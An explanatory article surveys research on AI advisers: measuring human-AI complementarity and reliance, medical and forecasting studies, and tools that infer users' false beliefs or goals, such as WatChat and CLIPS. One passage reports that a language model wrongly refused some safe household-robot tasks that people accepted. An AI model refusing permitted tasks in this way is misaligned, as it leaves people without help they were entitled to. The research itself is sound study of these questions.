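# Making AI advisers that users can understand and that model their users' reasoning

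## What is asked of an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the final decision to them. Radiologists see suspicious spots circled on a scan, judges see risk scores for defendants, and many people now ask a chatbot before they sign a lease or change a medicine. They can follow the advice, ignore it or use part of it. Researchers study what an AI adviser needs, besides being right most of the time, to help people make better decisions than they would without it. Their answers come from the psychology of advice, cognitive science and computer science, and some of them conflict.

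An ear doctor may see no sign of disease behind the eardrum in a photograph that software labels "otitis media with effusion" (fluid in the middle ear). Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied similar disagreements in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They had three professors and ten residents diagnose 100 photographs, then do so again three months later with the software's label in view. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the label in 499 cases. They went with the label in 395 of these and were right in 379. In the 104 cases where they did not, they were right in only 33.

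So following the software was mostly a good bet. But the doctors had very little to go on when they chose.

The software's only input was the photograph, so it gave the same label to a professor who had considered fluid and dismissed it as to a junior resident who had never thought of it. The professor might need a reason to look again at one patch of the eardrum, while the resident might need to learn what fluid looks like.

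The doctors had no way to tell which labels were reliable, because Yi and colleagues showed them only the label, without a confidence score or any marking of the part of the picture that had mattered. Junior residents who did not follow the label were right in 8 of 48 cases and professors in 11 of 26, so even the professors were wrong more often than right. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed the same problem among radiologists in a large US hospital, who used AI tools in their daily work to read images for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age. One breast radiologist compared the specks of calcium that the tool had marked with the ones it had not, and said, "They all look identical to me". Only the lung radiologists regularly used results that contradicted them. They zoomed in on each marked spot, changed the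 contrast and pulled up older scans until they could make sense of the mark. The breast radiologists, who had over 100 patients a day and under three minutes for each, did not do this.

An adviser and its user can also disagree because they mean different things by the same words. The ear software has another disease label, "chronic otitis media", which the specialists who labelled its training pictures used for a visible hole in the eardrum. In *Induction of Nitric Oxide and Its Role in Otitis Media*, the same term means an inflammation of the middle ear that has lasted more than three months. According to a table of definitions in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Otitis Media*, the suppurative form requires both a hole and long-term discharge, but experts have not settled how long the discharge must last. A doctor who goes by duration cannot diagnose the chronic disease from a single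 photograph. That doctor and the software could agree about every feature of the ear and still give different diagnoses. Higher accuracy would not help, because the software's accuracy is only its agreement with the labels.

### Three requirements

*Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements that match these failures. The paper is about "thought partners", which include advisers and also systems that plan a meal or draft a story with someone.

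The system should understand the user. It should take account of the person's goals, plans, beliefs (including false ones) and limited time and memory, and adapt its approach for an expert, a layperson or a child. The user should also understand the system, so its behaviour has to be legible and its messages easy to grasp intuitively. Both should understand the world. Collins and colleagues ask for a system that is accurate and knowledgeable, and that works with a representation of the problem that the user shares. A representation is the set of features, concepts and similarities in which a person or a system encodes a domain. These requirements can be met without settling whether a machine has subjective experience. To understand the user in the sense meant here, the system only has to hold the right kind of information about the person and adjust its advice to that information.

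Collins and colleagues want AI advisers to be accurate, efficient, fair and low in cost, but people want that from any tool. They argue that a partner in thinking differs from other tools in its relationship to the user. In programming, one of their examples, a tool can complete a line of code correctly and still not help a programmer who wants to know why the program fails, because a good answer depends on what that programmer knows. Accuracy is also part of their requirement about the world, but a system can be accurate without understanding its users or being understandable to them.

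*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested how people respond to decision aids that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. To learn which cases people find hard, the researchers first had about 300 people judge 50 cases in one of three tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years. They then created the aids by flipping a fixed share of the true answers. One type of aid was wrong exactly where most people are wrong, another was wrong only where most people are right, and a third made its mistakes at random. A further 596 people judged 50 cases with one of these aids, with feedback on the first 25 so that they could get to know it. When an aid contradicted their first answer, people switched to its answer 43% of the time if it made humanlike mistakes and 26% of the time if it erred only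 where most people are right. They also rated the latter aid as less accurate, although its accuracy was the same.

That aid had more to offer because it was right where people go wrong. Its users' accuracy rose slightly more, but they fell further short of what they could have gained because they rejected so much of its advice. The aids were synthetic and the participants were online workers, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over to doctors, though the tension between being predictable and adding something new likely does. A system that makes the same mistakes as its user is easy to predict but adds little, while one built purely to fill the user's gaps may be so unfamiliar that the user cannot tell when to trust it. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues suspect that designers will have to trade off how predictable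 a system is against how much it adds.

### Measuring how people take advice

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used the judge-advisor set-up, the standard procedure in advice research. The person, called the judge, gives a first judgement, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgement. Psychologists developed the procedure for human advisers, but the same order is also used outside the laboratory. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched followed regulatory guidelines by forming their own view before they opened the tool's result.

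When the judgement is a number, researchers compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that two cities lie 400 km apart, sees the advice "500 km" and settles on 430 km has moved 30 of the 100 km towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

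Diagnoses and other choices between categories need a different count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which exactly one of the two sides is right:

| First judgement | Advice | User keeps the first judgement | User switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

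Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. When a person's first judgement agrees with the advice, the procedure cannot show whether they relied on it.

The ear experiment gives a feel for these terms, and for how slippery they are. The doctors accepted a wrong label 16 times. They refused the label and ended up wrong 71 times. The software was wrong on 5 of the 100 photographs, which makes 65 readings across 13 doctors, and 49 of those are the 16 wrong labels that the doctors accepted and the 33 that they rightly refused. That leaves at most 16 of the 71 refusals in which the label was wrong too, so the doctors under-relied at least 55 times. By that count under-reliance was more than three times as common as over-reliance. But the software was right far more often than wrong, so the doctors had many more chances to refuse good advice than to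 accept bad. As a rate, in the conflicts, they accepted between a quarter and a third of the wrong labels and refused only about one in seven of the right ones. Both descriptions are true of the same doctors. (The three-month gap adds some noise. In 33 readings a doctor dropped a correct first diagnosis that the label had supported, which suggests that doctors read the same picture differently on different days.)

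Under-reliance also occurs outside ear medicine. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining the gullet disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

Designers usually hope for complementarity, meaning that the user and system together do better than either does alone. Yi and colleagues' doctors did not achieve this on the main diagnosis. They were right in 64% of readings by themselves and 90% with the software, but the software alone was right in 95%, so a doctor who copied every label it gave would have outperformed the group.

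Copying the system's advice is a good policy only when the person knows nothing relevant that the system lacks. This was true in the experiment, where the doctor and the software saw the same still picture. In a clinic, the doctor also knows how long the ear has been running and whether the child has stopped answering to its name. Such private knowledge is one of the better reasons to leave a decision with a person even when the software does better on average. *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (2006) recommends a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which the person leaves to the model whatever it already takes into account and concentrates on the rest. This is sensible, but it requires the person to know what the model takes into account.

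That knowledge belongs to the user's mental model of the system. A mental model is a person's picture of how something behaves. People have mental models of the ear as well as of the software. The system's counterpart is its user model, which is whatever it represents about the user's beliefs, goals, skills and likely errors. A user model can be explicit, as in WatChat, a program that infers which false belief made a programmer expect a different result, or CLIPS, which infers a person's goal from their actions and instructions. It can also be implicit, as a pattern inside a neural network that no engineer wrote down.

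Psychologists have studied people who receive advice much more than people who give it. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies and found that 93% took the perspective of the decision maker or advisee, while under 15% took the adviser's. In the typical laboratory study, the adviser is anonymous and has no past or future relationship with the advisee, so has hardly anything to build a user model from.

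### The disagreement over user models

Researchers disagree about whether an AI adviser needs a user model and where it should come from. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues want the person's beliefs, goals and limits written explicitly into a structured probabilistic model that the system updates and people can inspect and edit. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, favour a mixture in which a language model proposes interpretations of a person and a separate record keeps the evidence, the uncertainty and the history, though they grant that such models have historically taken a great deal of engineering. Others expect the user model to come from data at scale, because they think people's reasons are more varied than any list an engineer could write. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) supplies some of that data, with 10,174 notes from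 1,058 users on what they were thinking while they talked to a chatbot. The notes improved predictions of the users' behaviour by a relative 41.7%. Still others would design systems to avoid the need for a user model. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), want radiologists and AI to have clearly separate jobs, and Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a version in which the AI handles routine cases alone and doctors get the ambiguous ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tests another approach, which gives people evidence along with a prediction so they can weigh it themselves. *AI and World Models* (2026) supports giving systems a user model, but urges caution about all such models because the system will often have little specific evidence about the user's state of mind, and human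 theories of other minds, the obvious template, are themselves unreliable.

Whichever side is right, a team that sets out to build an adviser first has to find out which mistakes, if any, the user and the system could correct in each other. If there are some, the team next models the user, which can mean trying to infer the belief behind a particular mistake, predicting choices and errors from data, or finding out what a language model already infers about the user in conversation. The team then decides when to give advice, how to help the user foresee what the system will do and where it fails, and how to explain where the user's reasoning and the system's diverge. An explanation is no use if its words mean different things to the user and the system, so the team also has to check that their concepts match, and sometimes to teach the user a concept that only the system has. Finally, the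 team tests the adviser with real users.

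## Measuring what the user and the system can correct in each other

The ear software mislabelled 5 of the 100 photographs, so even a doctor who never erred could have raised its accuracy by only 5 percentage points. A team can work out such a limit before building anything. It collects cases with known answers, has users judge them without help, runs the system on the same cases, and counts how often each is right where the other is wrong.

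Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did this for people and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Opportunity is the share of cases where the user is right and the system is wrong, so the user could correct the system. Risk is the share where the user is wrong and the system is right, so going with the user would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

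Adding up the rows and columns gives each side's accuracy. People were right on 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5% of the questions and the model on 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would fail only where both are wrong, and would reach the ceiling of 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. The ceiling exceeds the accuracy of the better source by the smaller of opportunity and risk, here 12.7 points.

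The two accuracies alone do not determine the ceiling. With people at 62.5% and the model at 65.3%, the opportunity could be anywhere from zero, if people also missed every question the model missed, to 34.7%, if they got all of those questions right. If their errors were independent, people would correctly answer 62.5% of the questions the model missed, and the opportunity would be 21.7%. The actual figure is 9 points lower because people and the model tend to miss the same questions.

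The test had 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, others whether a household robot should carry out a task or which statements about a culture were true. Shi and colleagues recruited raters online and analyzed answers from 416 of them. They used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer, which slightly overstates how accurate an adviser's user would be, since an adviser normally has one user at a time. They also kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so many other tasks will offer a smaller opportunity than the 12.7% found here. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found an opportunity of 8.9% with a different mix of questions and GPT-5-mini, which was 19 points more accurate than people.

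In these tests, however, the people and the model had the same text. Real users often also know things that aren't in the text, and tests on written cases don't measure the corrections that this knowledge would let them make.

### Luck and real corrections

Some of any measured opportunity is due to luck. A person who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will be right on about half of the questions the system gets wrong, and the measure will include those answers as opportunity even though nobody can use them to correct the system.

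This matters for one of the eight datasets, Attune, where the task is to identify which of two chatbot replies someone had preferred. On the test questions, people were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, and the measured ceiling was 70.4%. If Sonnet were paired with a coin flip instead, the expected ceiling would be 76.7%. The apparent 17-point room for improvement between Sonnet and the measured ceiling could therefore be mostly noise, and a team that sees such a result should first check whether its users do better than chance.

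Real corrections tend to cluster in recognisable kinds of cases. Among the household tasks that spelled out each object and action, people rightly refused 48 dangerous ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only 2 that people accepted. A split of 48 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. On safe tasks, Sonnet rightly accepted 15 that people refused, while people rightly accepted only 1 that Sonnet refused. Designers can use this pattern, since users seem to need more help avoiding needless refusals than spotting danger.

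A cluster may also show that the system needs a small repair. In the questions about cultures, raters marked each proposed answer as true or false. Where Sonnet had marked several answers as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. Where it had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Of the 1,227 questions, 1,141 had exactly one true answer. Telling the model that most questions have only one true answer might provide much of the benefit of people's corrections without asking anyone.

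In this test, people were a better choice than another model for a second opinion on a model's answers. The ceiling for people paired with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 78.1% to 79.1% on the test questions, against 74.9% for the two models paired with each other. People were less accurate than either model over the full set, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes.

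### Why the gain is hard to collect

The ceiling assumes that someone knows whether to believe the person or the system. A simple substitute is routing, in which a rule picks one of their answers for each question, usually by comparing how confident they are. Compared with using the system alone, routing gains a correct answer for each opportunity case the rule gives to the person and loses one for each risk case. It therefore improves on the system only if the rule gives the person more opportunity cases than risk cases.

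Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. One cause is that confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 64% for the raters, whose confidence was measured by how much they agreed with each other. With Gemini, one fitted rule always chose the model's answer, so it missed all 418 questions on which people could have corrected the model.

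Routing uncertain cases to people has worked elsewhere. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences for factual errors. The system was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority answer on 80.6%. The researchers ran the system 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were. On the 280 sentences where its answers were least consistent, the system was right on 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences made about 30 more answers correct and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the system had found, but not its verdict.

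This task differed from the others because the AI's low confidence marked the cases where people were better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment in which all the AI advisers were 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person with the adviser did better than either the person or the adviser alone.

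An adviser leaves the choice to the user instead of to a rule, and its advice can reduce the opportunity, meaning the share of questions that the user gets right and the system gets wrong. In one method that Shi and colleagues tested, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy was 36.7% among unaided raters and 20.6% among assisted ones. On questions that Sonnet got right, assistance raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 61.7%, compared with 62.5% without assistance. A team that measured only overall accuracy would therefore miss the drop in the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7.1%. A second method split each question into parts and filled in most of them with Gemini's answers. With this method, accuracy on the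 questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The size of these drops is uncertain. The records do not show that the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random, and on two datasets the benchmark models had web search but the assistants did not. Xu and colleagues had earlier shown people two candidate answers on questions where the model was unsure, and accuracy on the model's errors did not fall. It rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Still, a team should measure opportunity with unaided users and then again with the adviser.

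Errors in handling data can also distort the comparison. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first had more than seven unaided answers per question and about three assisted ones, and the unaided group looked better simply because more people voted. On another, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers without warning because of how people had typed them. They corrected both errors before the final analysis.

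### What doctors do with the opportunity

The raters in these studies were online workers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) re-analysed seven experiments from which the same quantities can be calculated for doctors. All seven used the judge-advisor set-up, and the figures are percentages of diagnoses.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Opportunity | Risk | Ceiling | Doctors with AI |
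|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3 | 80.2 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 94.6 | 77.3 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3 | 70.0 | 9.9 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 66.4 |
| Spine X-rays | 78.8 | 77.8 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 95.1 | 88.2 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73.0 | 83.5 | 9.4 | 19.9 | 92.9 | 77.9 |
| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | 77.7 | 80.8 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 89.7 | 80.3 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6 | 80.0 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 94.6 | 84.2 |
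| Growths in the large bowel | 76.9 | 72.9 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 87.0 | 80.2 |

Doctors with AI did better than they had alone in all seven tasks. They outdid both themselves and the AI in three: spine X-rays, ulcerative colitis and growths in the large bowel. In each of those the doctors had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. (In five of the seven experiments the AI was simulated, so the opportunity there depends partly on where the researchers placed its mistakes.)

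Campagner and colleagues prove when doctors with AI outperform both doctors alone and the AI alone, assuming doctors change their minds only when the AI disagrees with them. Doctors with AI beat the AI alone exactly when they keep a right diagnosis against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong one against right advice. They beat doctors alone exactly when they switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice. Doctors met the second condition in all seven experiments but failed the first in four. With the knee scans, for instance, they kept a right diagnosis against wrong advice 202 times and a wrong one against right advice 238 times.

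Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes doctors less likely to step in when it errs. Their counts better fit a different explanation, that doctors tended to keep their own diagnoses whether those were right or wrong. Across the four failed experiments, doctors kept 1,019 of the 1,188 right diagnoses that the AI contradicted, but they also rejected the AI's advice in 1,339 of the 2,016 cases where it was right and they were wrong. An adviser for these doctors would mostly need to help them notice when they are mistaken. Encouraging them to challenge the AI more could even lower their accuracy.

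### Shared errors in forecasting

A user who has no correct answers to check the system's past work against will also have trouble telling whether its estimate adds new information. Suppose a scientist gives an experiment a 60% chance of success and a language model gives it 70%. The model's estimate may reflect information the scientist lacks, or it may be based on the same optimistic papers the scientist has read.

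Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when a person can safely use such a forecast. If the person knows exactly how the model's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them helps. If the person knows only that the forecasts track the truth to at least some degree, there is a rule for combining the two that is sure to help as long as the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so that the model tends to err low where the person errs high. When the errors are positively correlated, such a rule exists only if

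γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. The more errors the two share, the better the model has to be, or the worse the person. Relying on the model then looks more like replacing a weak forecaster than like complementing a good one.

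They then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The errors were positively correlated in both datasets, at 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The higher figure probably overstates how similarly people and models think. On a yes-or-no question, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons.

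Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models more useful by prompting them to correct likely human errors, argue against the usual view or draw on different information. Several prompts lowered the correlation, but it became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, falling to −0.338 with the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments. In that case the model's own forecasts got worse, but combining them with the people's forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the people's forecasts alone. A less accurate adviser can therefore be more useful, but prompting is not a reliable way to get one.

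### The record across many experiments

Researchers did not always compare a human-AI pair's performance with that of both the person alone and the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that earlier studies had found that AI explanations helped people in settings where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best pair.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large synthesis to apply the stricter standard. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone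 (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone where people had been more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI where the AI had been more accurate (g = −0.54).

Two of the tasks came from the same experiment and used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. This seems right for the reviews, where people were close to guessing and had little basis for overruling the AI.

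Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a synthesis on generative AI for which AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each step. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the results include a measurement of the AI alone, so the other nine-tenths cannot show whether the pair achieved complementarity.

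These averages reflect only the advisers and conditions that researchers tested. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis and found that only 10 had any condition in which people learned the right answers during the task. Explanations were associated with losses when people got no such feedback (g = −0.31) and with gains when they did (g = 0.3), though the uncertainty range for the gains includes zero and no experiment had varied the feedback itself. People can hardly learn when to trust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong, so the pooled losses may understate what a well-designed adviser could do.

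### Is complementarity the right goal?

Some researchers think that complementarity is too narrow a goal. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) collects the objections before defending the concept. Complementarity is a relative standard, so two poor judges can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. A tiny gain that takes hours of extra work counts the same as a large one that takes little. There is also little theory of how a person and a system should combine what they know. Finally, complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to believe the software about the current patient.

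*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds that working with an AI changes the user. In one experiment it cites, students who had practised with an AI later did worse without it than students who had never used it. In another, AI suggestions improved writers' stories but made the stories more alike. A one-off accuracy test would have measured only the improvement.

Ferrario and colleagues accept these objections and give complementarity a smaller role. They base their defence on reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient cannot check a diagnosis, but can reasonably ask whether this kind of doctor, using this software in this way, has a good record. Past complementarity is evidence that the process is reliable, alongside proper validation, training and monitoring. It is not necessary,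 because a doctor who simply follows a perfect system is perfectly reliable but cannot improve on it. It is also not sufficient, as the example of the two poor judges shows. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report how much time and effort each gain took.

This is a sensible role for complementarity, though it gives up much of what made the concept attractive as a target. It also leaves open what an adviser should be compared with, which depends on the alternative to using it. An adviser that leaves doctors less accurate than the software alone is hard to justify on accuracy if the hospital could let the software decide. But if the law requires a doctor to decide, the fair comparison is with the doctor alone, and by that standard the average adviser in both syntheses already helps.

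## Inferring the belief behind a user's mistake

A pupil works out 408 − 384 and writes 124 instead of 24. This may be a slip, or the pupil may be borrowing ten for the middle column without taking it off the hundreds. If so, they will probably also write 45 for 561 − 526, when the answer is 35. A tutor who knows about the habit can correct it, while one who knows only that the answer is wrong can do little more than set another sum.

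*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns this faulty procedure and 100 others from research on school mathematics into short programs. The idea goes back to BUGGY (Brown and Burton, 1978), a system that represented a pupil's error as a small edit to a correct procedure. It could use the edited procedure to explain a mistake, predict the next one and generate problems that would expose the error. A collection of such edits is called a bug library.

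To let an adviser infer the belief behind a user's mistake, its designers list the beliefs the user might hold and work out what each would lead the user to expect or do. The adviser then uses Bayes' rule to compare those predictions with what the user says and does.

### Bayes' rule and a surprised programmer

In the programming language JavaScript, the sort command turns [10, 9, 1] into [1, 10, 9]. It compares the numbers as text, character by character, so 10 comes before 9 just as "an" comes before "b" in a dictionary. Suppose a programmer says they expected [1, 9, 10]. They may believe that sort compares numbers by size. Or they may understand the command but have misread the list, or believe that it keeps the original order but have mistyped their answer.

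Each candidate belief needs two numbers. The prior is how probable the belief was before the programmer said anything. The likelihood is how probable their remark would be if they held that belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total for all candidates, so that the results add up to 1:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all candidates)

With made-up but plausible numbers, this gives:

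| What the programmer believes about sort | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It compares numbers as text (correct) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| It compares numbers by size | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.95 |
| It keeps the original order | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

One remark has raised the second belief from 0.3 to 0.95, and the adviser can reasonably explain that sort compares text.

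The result depends on what the programmer revealed. If they had said only that they were surprised, the likelihood would have been 0.95 under each false belief and 0.02 under the correct one, giving posteriors of 0.02 for the correct belief and 0.59 and 0.39 for the false ones. An adviser that then explained number sorting would have a good chance of correcting a belief the programmer doesn't hold, so it should ask a question first.

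The best question is the one that the candidates would answer most differently. The usual measure is expected information gain, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes from work by Lindley in 1956. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all candidates)

where p is the probability of each candidate. Two equally probable candidates have an entropy of 1 bit. The expected gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer. The surprised programmer's three candidates have an entropy of 1.10 bits. If programmers always answer as their belief dictates, three possible questions compare as follows:

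| What will sort make of this list? | Compares as text | Compares by size | Keeps the order | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 20, 100] | [100, 20, 3] | [3, 20, 100] | [3, 20, 100] | 0.14 bits |
| [10, 2] | [10, 2] | [2, 10] | [10, 2] | 0.98 bits |
| [8, 30, 2] | [2, 30, 8] | [2, 8, 30] | [8, 30, 2] | 1.10 bits |

The first list is nearly useless because the two leading beliefs predict the same answer. The last one separates all three.

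Many tutoring systems apply Bayes' rule to the simpler question of whether a pupil has mastered a skill. In knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, the tutor keeps a probability of mastery for each skill and updates it after every answer, allowing for lucky guesses and slips. Suppose the probability is 0.5, pupils who know the skill slip 10% of the time, and those who don't know it guess right 20% of the time. A right answer raises the probability to 0.82, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.11. The tutor then raises the probability slightly after each exercise because the pupil may have learned from it. This is a good way to decide when to move on, but it doesn't identify what the pupil wrongly believes.

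### WatChat: false beliefs as buggy programs

In *WatChat*, Chandra, Collins and colleagues (2024) built a bug library for programmers. They wrote an interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript expressions, with 32 optional bugs, each matching a false belief that a programmer might hold. One bug makes sort compare numbers by size, and another makes lists start at position 1 instead of 0. With some bugs switched on, the interpreter behaves as a programmer with the matching beliefs would expect JavaScript to behave.

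There are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations of bugs. When a result surprises the user, WatChat searches for the most probable combination that would have produced a different result. It gives every bug the same prior, so combinations with fewer bugs count as more probable. A constraint solver finds an answer within milliseconds because it can rule out huge numbers of combinations without trying each one.

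For example, the expression [3, 4, 11, 10].sort()[1] takes the item at position 1 of the sorted list, and JavaScript returns 11. WatChat asks whether the programmer expected 10, 3 or 4. Someone who expected 10 was counting from 1, and someone who expected 4 thought sort orders numbers by size. Someone who expected 3 made both mistakes. WatChat then explains only the points this programmer got wrong.

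A second version of WatChat covers 25 false beliefs about Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their files. It also uses people's actions as evidence of what they believe. In Git, creating a branch (a separate line of work) does not move the user onto it. A user who creates a branch and keeps working without switching to it may well think Git has already switched, so WatChat gives that belief more weight.

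The researchers compared WatChat with people and with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They recruited 25 people, who wrote 200 explanations of 11 surprising results, and had GPT-4 write 55. Four of the researchers rated all the explanations without knowing where each came from. They judged 35% of GPT-4's explanations incorrect, 6% of people's and none of WatChat's. WatChat's result is unsurprising, since it assembles its explanations from statements its designers had written.

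In one pair of cases, the program was the same but the questioner expected a different result. People and WatChat explained a different point in each case, while GPT-4 tended to make the same point in both. GPT-4's explanations were also about five times as long as people's. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Chandra and colleagues have not tested WatChat's explanations on confused programmers, so the results also don't show that it helps anyone.

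### CLIPS: goals from actions and words

An adviser may also need to know what the user is trying to do. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers the user's goal from actions and instructions together. In one of its household tasks, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't specify how many, but the plates suggest three of each.

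The candidates here are goals, and the likelihood is how probable the person's actions would be for each goal. A model of a perfect planner would be too strict, because a single wrong turn would rule out the true goal. CLIPS therefore uses a formula for noisily rational choice:

P(action) = exp(−β × cost of the action) / (sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions)

The cost of an action is the expected total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. The number β sets how reliably people choose the action with the lowest cost. If one route to a key takes 10 steps and another takes 12, a person with β = 0.5 chooses the shorter one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 2 chooses it 98% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random. When β is above 0, taking the longer route to a key is evidence, but not proof, that the person wants something else.

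Inferring goals from actions in this way is called inverse planning. CLIPS also uses what the person says. A language model estimates how probable the person's words would be under each possible plan, and CLIPS combines this with the evidence from their actions using Bayes' rule.

CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both of them, so it could mistake its own behaviour for part of the person's plan. For example, if it had not moved yet, it might infer that the person wanted something that required no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prevented this by leaving CLIPS's actions out of the evidence.

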